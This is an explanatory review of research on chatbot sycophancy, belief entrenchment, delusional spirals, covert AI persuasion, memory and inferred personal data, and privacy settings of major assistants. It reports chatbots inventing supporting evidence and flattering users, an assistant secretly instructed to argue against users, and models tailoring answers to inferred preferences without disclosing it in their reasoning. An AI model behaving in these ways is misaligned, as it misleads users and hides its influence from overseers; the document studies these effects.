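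An assistant that really was right 80% of the time might have disagreed with Hugo. Given his initial confidence of 60%, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%, and a disagreement would have lowered his confidence to 27%. His average confidence across both possible answers would have stayed at 60%, whereas the agreeable assistant can only raise it.

Hugo is partly protected if he knows that assistants tend to agree with users. Suppose he thinks this one agrees automatically half the time and is otherwise right 80% of the time. He then expects it to agree with a true claim 90% of the time and with a false one 60% of the time, so its agreement multiplies his odds by only 1.5, and one answer raises his confidence to 69%. Disagreement from other sources also helps. If Hugo's confidence has reached 96% and a friend who is right 80% of the time disagrees, it falls back to 86%. If a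 second, equally reliable friend also disagrees, it falls to 60%.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a longer version of this process. Their user starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule perfectly. In each round, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports or makes up whatever best supports the opinion she just stated.

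The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations when every answer was sycophantic. Even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

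Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem, but the chatbot still misled users by choosing which facts to mention. Users were also misled less often when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along. These users were most vulnerable to moderate sycophancy, because they could easily detect a chatbot that nearly always agreed. Even with both remedies, users became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of the answers were sycophantic.

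The simulation shows that good reasoning does not fully protect a user from becoming certain of something false. But the simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often this happens to real people, who also read the news and talk to friends.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreement affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. In three experiments, 2,405 people in the United States considered a personal conflict and received replies that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past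 in an eight-turn live chat. The table shows how average ratings after sycophantic replies differed from those after non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

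The effect was smallest when people discussed their own lives, though it was still about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label saying who had written it made a significant difference. In the experiment with labels, the effect was larger among people who considered the adviser objective. This fits Hugo's case, since agreement sways him more when he thinks the assistant is more reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also reported that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

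Everyone in these experiments received advice. An agreeable assistant left people surer of themselves than a less agreeable one did, but they might have been just as sure if they had never asked. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the Reddit readers, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by lowering people's confidence.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and included a neutral comparison, a chat about cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. The first experiment covered gun control and used GPT-4o, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare and used GPT-5. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to compare chatbots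 that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

Brief conversations with a chatbot told to validate people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one told to challenge their views made their attitudes less so. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation made people enjoy the chat more. An assistant could therefore stop validating its users and still entrench their views if it kept selecting facts that suited them. People also saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so Hugo's mistake about his source may be common.

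Chatbots without such instructions seem to behave differently. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Their own experiment is the strongest evidence against entrenchment. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after a similar chat with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

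The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With a more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82.3% expected it to widen the gap.

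A likely explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, as Hugo could. If 62% of the considerations support a person's leaning, some of the other 38% may be new to them. The ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned how much flattery to discount.

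People also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. A person may therefore move towards a more moderate view and feel surer of it.

The results may also differ because the tasks differ. Few people have a settled opinion about how to divide three dollars with a stranger, whereas many have held a view on abortion for years and share it with their friends. One-sided support could plausibly harden political attitudes while a short chat improves an unfamiliar decision. In both studies, though, people ended up further apart or more extreme with a more sycophantic chatbot than with a less sycophantic one.

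In another experiment, reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule while a chatbot gave them feedback. Because the puzzle has a correct answer, researchers can tell whether people's confidence is justified. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as supporting what one already believes.

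### Delusional spirals

Some people have developed bizarre beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases. In one, an accountant with no history of mental illness began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. It labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as showing at least one marker of sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for example by describing an idea as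 worth billions. They sometimes also explained away contrary evidence.

These logs cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The researchers deliberately studied people who had come to harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no ordinary users for comparison. A person who is becoming delusional may also write messages that draw more agreement from a chatbot. The markers of sycophancy are broad. One of the most common, found in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, was summarizing what the user had just said, which need not involve unwarranted agreement.

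The study also did not test personalisation, although one case resembles it. A user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations and kept refining it, which is roughly what a memory feature does automatically.

Small average effects do not rule out severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot seriously misled one user in 1,000, an hour-long experiment with 1,500 people would include only one or two such users on average, and the harm might take weeks of use to develop. At the same rate, a chatbot with a billion users would seriously mislead a million of them.

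### When the chatbot argues against the user

Chatbots can also weaken beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If strength of belief follows a bell curve, that would move an average believer to about the 33rd percentile of belief among people who had not had the conversation.

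A field experiment tested whether an assistant could change people's minds during ordinary use. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters, used a specially built assistant for four weeks to get to know it and then for another eight. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

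The hidden arguments had little effect partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to make them. After five weeks, only a third of that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still had not had such a conversation by the end. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. When they instructed it to present social media favourably, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

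A sycophantic assistant depends less on finding a chance to raise a topic than one engaged in hidden persuasion, because it responds to views that the user brings up, and people are more likely to bring up things they care about. The small effect of hidden persuasion is therefore weak evidence that long-term agreement is harmless. It is better evidence that an assistant has little influence on beliefs its users seldom discuss with it.

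### What personal information adds

The agreeable chatbots in the experiments by Cheng, Rathje and Conlon and their colleagues responded to views that people expressed in the conversation or to fixed scenarios. The experiments did not test whether a stored profile or memories of earlier conversations changed the effect. Their results on sycophancy apply to personalised assistants only to the extent that personalisation makes an assistant more sycophantic. The assistant in the field experiment could use preferences that people brought from another AI product, but the researchers did not compare it with an assistant that lacked those preferences.

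Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, assigned 266 people to one of three groups and one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o told to oppose them. In one of these two groups, the chatbot also received the person's age, education, occupation, self-description, psychological traits and written opinion on the topic. The table shows the average size of the change in each side's position on a five-point scale, for the people kept in the analysis.

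| Group | People | Change in the person's position | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 83 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified opinion shifts in both people and chatbots, but the evidence for people is very weak. Neither chatbot changed people's opinions significantly more than the fixed statement did, and the difference between the two chatbots was 0.06 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. Six people in the personalised group and one in the standard group moved so far that they swapped sides with the chatbot, but numbers this small could easily be due to chance. The measure also ignores direction, so a person who became more extreme counts the same as one who became more moderate. Some of the movement is probably noise, since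 people often give a different rating when asked again.

The chatbots moved much further than the people. They began by opposing the user and on average ended up nearer the middle. They moved 0.29 points further with personal information, but the standard error was about 0.17, so this difference could also be due to chance. Users noticed only part of the chatbots' shift. Someone who consults an assistant to test an opinion may therefore face less opposition as the conversation goes on.

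Larger studies also suggest that personal information adds little to persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with almost 77,000 people and 19 models, and found that personalisation mattered less than how developers had trained and instructed the model. The effect may depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues describe earlier research in which random and targeted messages both changed opinions about basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted an opinion on immigration policy.

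An assistant can agree with a user just by knowing what they think, without having to find an argument that would persuade them. If a user says in his question that he supports building a bypass, a stored note of that opinion gives the assistant almost nothing new. The note matters more when he asks a neutral question, such as what usually happens to traffic after a town builds a bypass, because the assistant could then lean towards the answer he hopes for even though his question doesn't reveal it. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers could give people the same assistant for several months, with memory on for some and off for others, and then compare their opinions on the subjects they had discussed.

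### Challenges from outside the conversation

An agreeable assistant creates an echo chamber only if its user also stops encountering other views. The most relevant evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. They ran five studies, one lasting three weeks, with a total of 3,075 people, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. As the title indicates, dealing with other people came to feel harder and less satisfying.

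If those people then spent less time with friends who contradict them, they would lose the kind of disagreement that brought Hugo back to 60%. But people don't always avoid conversations that feel like an effort. Close friends also can't be relied on to challenge a person, because many of them share the person's views or take their side in a quarrel.

People might also choose assistants that challenge them less. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and in those by Cheng and colleagues, they were more willing to return to the chatbot that had endorsed their behaviour. However, existing assistants may already agree about as much as their users like. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version, people rated the sycophantic one as slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage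 points less likely to want it again.

People can also limit challenges to their views within a conversation by asking one-sided questions. Participants in the search experiment by Sharma and colleagues did this when the chatbot favoured their view. None of these experiments recorded what people read or whom they talked to during the rest of the day. The claim that users meet fewer challenges elsewhere has the least direct evidence of the four premises.

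### From individual users to a divided society

Suppose Hugo's neighbour Iris is 60% sure that the bypass will not reduce traffic. If each of them gets two answers from the agreeable assistant, he will be 96% sure that it will work and she will be 96% sure that it won't. Their estimates of the chance that it will work will go from 20 to 92 percentage points apart. If an assistant that really was right 80% of the time had instead told both of them twice that the bypass would work, he would be 96% sure that it would and she would be 91% sure.

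This kind of division requires people to start on different sides of the same question. The participants who became surer that they had been right in a personal quarrel might lose a friend, but they did not join a political camp. Many delusions are also specific to one person. If an assistant's defaults lean the same way for everyone, users can become both more certain and more alike.

Polarisation can mean that people's opinions move further apart, or that they come to dislike the other side more, which researchers call affective polarisation. Experiments on social media have found only limited effects on either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. Some users saw about a third less content from like-minded sources for three months, which had no measurable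 effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets with different political leanings. Exposure to news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party, but he found no evidence that it changed their political opinions.

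These results are a reason to doubt that one-sided information automatically divides a society. They don't settle the question for assistants, because three months with fewer like-minded posts may not undo years of seeing them. An assistant also differs from a feed of many people's posts because it answers one person's question directly and can respond to each doubt.

Conversations with AI can even reduce polarisation. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) studied 527 Republicans and Democrats and found that the effect on attitudes towards the other side depended on how the dialogue was designed. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations in which a chatbot defied people's expectations of each party by voicing disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. Agreement can thus bring people closer together when it seems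 to come from an opponent. An assistant that has adopted its user's political outlook would have to disagree with the user to cause the same surprise.

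## What users can know about the data behind an answer

A user who suspects that an assistant is flattering her or leaving things out might ask what it knows about her. That is really four questions:

1. What information did the company collect?
2. What did the system infer from it?
3. Which of these things affected this answer?
4. What did the company use to train its models?

An honest answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose Julia asks an assistant for recipes without soft cheese or raw fish, and then asks how late in a pregnancy airlines let people fly. The assistant infers that she is pregnant, but she is planning a visit from her pregnant sister. When she later asks for ideas for a relaxing weekend, it leaves out the sauna. If the company told her that it stores her chats, she still wouldn't know about the inference. If it showed her the inference, she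 wouldn't know that this was why the assistant left out the sauna. Even a full explanation of the weekend answer wouldn't tell her whether her chats had also helped to train a model.

ChatGPT's memory can create the same confusion. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes saved memories and insights from past chats as separate parts of memory, so a user could find her list of saved memories empty while the assistant still used insights from her chats. The newer memory summary covers more, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can omit details. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI uses chats to help train models.

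### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 65 ChatGPT users. These 65 were among 80 users the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. All 80 requested copies of their own data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers.

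| Finding | Result | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved without an explicit request | 96% | No trigger word such as "remember" or "save" in the user's message |
| Personal data | 28% | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definitions |
| Psychological information | 52% | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state, such as desires and beliefs |
| Grounded in what the user had said | 84% | Average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history |

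The 96% could be too high, because the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are English and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. However, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study, searched for requests in four languages and allowed for misspellings. It still found no explicit request behind 95.4% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Users may not have objected to these entries, since many vegetarians, for example, would be glad not to repeat that they don't eat meat. But they may not have known about them, because in the researchers' own trials ChatGPT did not always display a notice when it saved something.

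The 28% is better read as the share of entries that contain details such as a name or an occupation, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably covers every entry in a named account. The figure is also imprecise, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. About 7% of entries contained data that the law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health.

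Preferences and goals made up 73% of the entries classed as psychological information, or about 38% of all entries, and a personalised assistant could hardly work without them. Emotions appeared in only about 7% of all entries. Some entries were still intimate, such as one recording a user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

The 84% figure measures overlap, so it does not show how many entries were correct. An entry can share most of its words with a conversation and still get the meaning wrong. The history used for comparison also included earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could make the next look well supported. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

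In a more useful check, GPT-4o assessed whether each entry followed from the user's history. It judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. At that rate, each person with memories would have almost three doubtful entries on average, although some of these were probably supported by uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

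The sample cannot show what ChatGPT stores about people in general. About 96% of the participants lived in the United States or Europe, nearly three quarters were men, and all were willing to share their chats. People with the most private conversations may well have declined to take part. The percentages are also calculated over entries, so participants with more memories affect them more. The study covered only ChatGPT's saved memories. It did not test the profiles that ChatGPT now builds in the background or how any entry affected an answer.

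Zaman and Hoque covered more countries, but they too studied the older saved memories. They warn that the system turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, and give the example of a cough that became a "persistent dry cough" in the user's profile. They did not count how often this happened. In their data, symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, which suggests that ChatGPT left many of them out.

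### Working out what the user never said

An assistant can store what a user says and also infer things the user didn't say. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A system could store the fact that she asked for sick leave, and could also infer her position at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. A list of what she has told the assistant would not include these inferences.

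Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model can infer from ordinary conversation. From the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries, they removed every message that a filter had flagged for stating a demographic trait. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, then guessed each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often the model is right when it assigns people to a group with what share of that group's members it finds.

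| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model could reliably identify someone's country or gender, the first 5% of their messages (about 20 for a typical participant) was usually enough. Some clues were obvious. For example, anyone writing in Portuguese was probably Brazilian.

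These averages hide large differences between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its written reasons, it often took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. A woman in Lagos who writes software could therefore get answers tailored to an American man.

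Political and psychological traits are harder to infer. In a group of 212 Indian users, the F1 score for voting preference was only 0.52. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared three models' personality estimates with the questionnaire scores of people in 555 interviews and urged caution about using such inferences in clinical work. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

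Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. The users rated 77% as accurate and were mostly curious rather than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. In one case, the model had treated details from a pasted job advertisement as facts about the applicant. The 77% is not a general accuracy rate, because participants chose half of the inferences themselves, the system picked the others for being sensitive, and people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves.

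Comfort with an inference depended on who would use it. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. So someone may accept an inference as part of a useful service without agreeing to its use elsewhere.

Kirk and colleagues worry that systems classify people by inference, without their consent. The risk is greatest when a system has little data about someone and fills the gaps with assumptions about people of the same age or nationality. Shrinkage can create the same problem, because the system has to decide which group's average to use. A wrong classification gives the user answers meant for somebody else, and even a correct one can reveal something the user chose not to mention. For example, people who decline to state their religion can't easily keep it private if they don't know which of their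 messages reveal it.

An early DeepMind chatbot had a rule against making assumptions about the user, which Kirk and colleagues mention as one remedy. If applied strictly, the rule would also stop an assistant from suggesting local restaurants to someone who says they live near San Francisco. A narrower rule could prohibit only assumptions about traits such as health, religion and politics.

### Attribution Shield

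Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it predicts what memory ChatGPT might save, warns the user if the memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn a statement that the user needs to stop smoking cannabis into a general question about ways to quit.

The researchers built versions of the tool from three openly available models, either by fine-tuning each model on about 87 examples from five users or by putting ten examples in its prompt. They then gave GPT-4o about 36 pairs of original and reworded messages and asked which message linked the user less closely to personal matters. GPT-4o chose the reworded message in 94.4% of pairs for the fine-tuned version and in every pair for the version with examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers judged that the reworded messages still led to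 equally useful answers in 87% of cases for the fine-tuned version and 91% for the other.

The researchers describe the 94% as the share of rewordings that prevent attribution, but the test only showed that these were less personal than the originals, and did not check whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from them. With 36 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 94.4% is also wide, roughly 82% to 98%.

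Rewording offers less protection when a user has a long history of questions. Zaman and Garimella identified many people's traits after removing explicit statements about them, so ten impersonal questions about quitting cannabis could reveal as much as one admission of using it. Rewording also makes replies less useful when the personal details matter. Someone who asks whether their symptoms suggest diabetes, for example, has to describe the symptoms. The tool is therefore most useful for general questions that happen to contain personal remarks.

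### Can an assistant explain a personalised answer?

In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), people who had told an assistant about a disability discussed how it later used that information. One wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark had prompted a comment and why that remark was relevant now. An assistant can easily write such an explanation, but the explanation may be false.

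*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. If Julia asks why the sauna was missing, the assistant may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the omission. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) nevertheless reports that models' explanations of themselves help an observer predict what the model will do with similar requests, which is the paper's criterion for a faithful explanation. If the assistant tells Julia that it left out the sauna because she is pregnant, a company could test that explanation by deleting the note about her pregnancy and checking whether the sauna reappears.

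Preferences from memory may be especially hard to trace. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each request came with evidence of a preference, such as the user's political leaning. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording a decision to do so:

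unrecorded tailoring = c × (1 − r)

In this formula, c is the share of answers that follow the preference, and r is the share of those answers in which the reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records it in 60% of them, unrecorded tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

In all 15 models, r was highest when the user's message stated the preference and lowest when the model had to infer it from material returned by a tool. An assistant that searches old chats for clues is closer to the second case. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when preferences came from tools than when they came from user messages. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for preferences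 in the user's message. These results concern the models' reasoning, and an explanation written for the user could be more or less reliable.

A log of retrieved memories is better evidence of what the model was given. But a model can ignore a memory that the system retrieves, and *HUSH-Bench* (2026) distinguishes retrieval from use in its tests. In one of its examples, a user asks for a quiet outing alone, and the retrieved memories include a bereavement and a family conflict. The log would list both without showing whether either affected the suggestions. It could also miss a profile that the system adds to every prompt without a search, and it would not show preferences that a developer had trained into the model's weights.

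ChatGPT has shown users some of the sources behind personalised answers since May 2026. VentureBeat describes this list as context reported by the model, separate from the retrieval logs that businesses keep, and warns that the two could conflict. The list can help a user find and correct an outdated memory, but it does not prove what caused an answer.

The most direct way to test whether a memory caused an answer is to run the same request without the memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) does this for unsafe answers, and attributes one to memory only if the answer is safe when the memory is removed. A single rerun can mislead, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the assistant leaves the sauna out of 30% of its weekend plans, whoever the user is. Even if Julia's note has no effect, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the assistant leaves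 the sauna out with the note and includes it without the note. If it left the sauna out in 14 of 20 runs with the note and 6 of 20 without it, chance would be a poor explanation, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

*ConMem* (2026) adds a separate check of whether the answer made substantial use of the memory, so that it doesn't attribute random differences to the memory. It can still be hard to tell which memory mattered. If two memories both imply that Julia is pregnant, removing only one may not change the answer. With nine memories, testing every combination 20 times would take 10,240 answers (512 × 20). Removing one memory at a time would take only 200, including 20 with all nine, but could miss the combined effect of the two memories about Julia.

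An assistant can truthfully tell a user which records it received if the system logs them and passes the log on. To say that a record changed the answer, the assistant would need the results of repeated reruns. Without these, saying that the record "may have affected" the answer would be more accurate than saying that the assistant gave the answer "because" of it.

### Whose ratings trained the shared model

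Rerunning a question without the user's profile shows the shared model's default behaviour, which partly reflects its raters' preferences. If those raters preferred long answers, a user who turns personalisation off will get long answers and won't find the reason in their own data.

Information about these raters has often been missing. In their 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues praised some alignment projects for reporting who their raters were, but found that others gave few details or none. They also noted that many projects gave raters detailed instructions on what counted as a good answer. A rating can therefore reflect those instructions as much as the rater's taste, and listing the raters' ages and countries would not show this.

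Useful documentation would give the number of raters, their countries and languages, the share of ratings that came from the most active raters, the instructions they received and how the developer handled disagreements. Ana could then see whether people like her had much influence on the default. But detailed descriptions could reveal who the raters are. When five contractors supply half of a data set, as in one of the early OpenAI projects, even their ages and countries might identify them to colleagues. The developer could then report how concentrated the ratings were and publish the instructions, but group personal details into broader categories.

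## What companies disclose and what the law requires

To find out how an assistant handles their data, users can check the company's settings and policies or use whatever legal rights they have. Companies change their settings often, and lawmakers have only recently begun to write rules for chatbots.

### Settings in the four main assistants

The table compares the personal versions of four assistants. The entries for ChatGPT come mainly from OpenAI's help page on memory and those for Gemini from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, both as of late October 2026. Those for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of the end of August. Meta describes its assistant on several pages from 2025 and 2026.

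| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is memory on by default? | Yes in 2025, except in much of Europe | Yes in 2025, where available; needs consent in the EU and UK | Yes | Remembers some details from one-to-one chats |
| What can users see? | A summary and a list of sources, both incomplete | A summary, for eligible users | Every stored topic | Stored details |
| Can users change it? | Edit and delete | Edit and delete | Edit, delete and export | Delete |
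| How long does data last? | Logs of deleted memories: up to 30 days | Chats: 18 months by default; reviewed chats: up to 3 years | Memories: until the user deletes them | Voice transcripts on Quest headsets: up to a year |
| Do chats train models? | If a setting is on | If a setting is on | If a setting is on | Yes |
| Do chats shape advertising? | Yes, in a US test from February 2026 | No | No | Yes, in most regions since December 2025 |

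Whether an assistant's memory is on by default often depends on where the user lives. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except the EU and some other European countries. PPC Land reported that Gemini began that year to learn from past chats unless users switched this off, but that Google did not offer the feature in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, recorded that Google extended the feature to those places in April 2026.

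The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a separate setting, and then it displays a notice each time it saves any. Even with that setting on, it never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Users who leave the setting off may have to repeat useful details, such as a gluten allergy, which Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives as an example of something they may want Claude to remember. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its memory is on, and OpenAI warns that such information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

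People who use Claude at work have less privacy than the table suggests. Their employer's administrators can't open individual memories in the settings, but they can export them. They can also export incognito chats, which Claude leaves out of its memory.

### What deleting a chat removes

Suppose Julia tells an assistant that she is looking for a new job, then deletes the chat. Gemini stops using the deleted chat to personalise later answers, but Claude keeps any memory made from it until she deletes that memory separately. An earlier version of Claude's memory removed deleted conversations from its summary, so someone who learned the old rule could easily assume that deleting the chat is still enough.

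ChatGPT can also keep a saved memory after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove the information completely, Julia would have to delete the memory, the chat and any stored file or connected email that mentions her job search. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the search. Turning memory off leaves her chats in place, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

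Even on Gemini, if Julia deletes a chat that a human reviewer has already read, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from her account. If she deletes an email from a connected app, Gemini may continue for several days to use information it drew from the email.

ChatGPT users can roughly rerun a request without memories by opening a temporary chat and selecting "Unpersonalized" before they start. Otherwise, temporary chats can use existing memories, though they never create new ones. Julia could ask for weekend ideas several times in ordinary chats and several times in unpersonalised ones, then compare how often ChatGPT suggests the sauna. She would learn whether her personal data as a whole made a difference, but not which item did.

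### Training and advertising

Turning off memory does not stop a company from training models on a user's chats. ChatGPT has a separate setting for training, called "Improve the model for everyone". Turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback on an answer. Google then also collects up to 24 hours of the surrounding chats, may use them to improve its models, and keeps what reviewers have seen for up to three years.

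Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats from personal accounts if users allowed it, and keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users got a prompt with the permission already switched on. Meta uses people's interactions with its assistant to improve its AI, and shares messages with selected partners when the assistant cannot answer a query.

Meta has also gone furthest in using conversations for advertising. Since 16 December 2025, it has used conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and advertisements in most regions, as Meta (2025) announced that October. Users can limit advertisements on particular topics, but MacRumors (2025) and Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep conversations out of the system was to stop using the assistant. People who have not linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts are partly protected,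 because Meta does not use their WhatsApp conversations with the assistant on those other accounts.

Meta excludes conversations about health, politics, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects from ad targeting. That protects a user who asks about morning sickness, but a question about pushchairs could also suggest a pregnancy without being about health. The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune that a chatbot might start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target, though she did not claim that Meta had done this.

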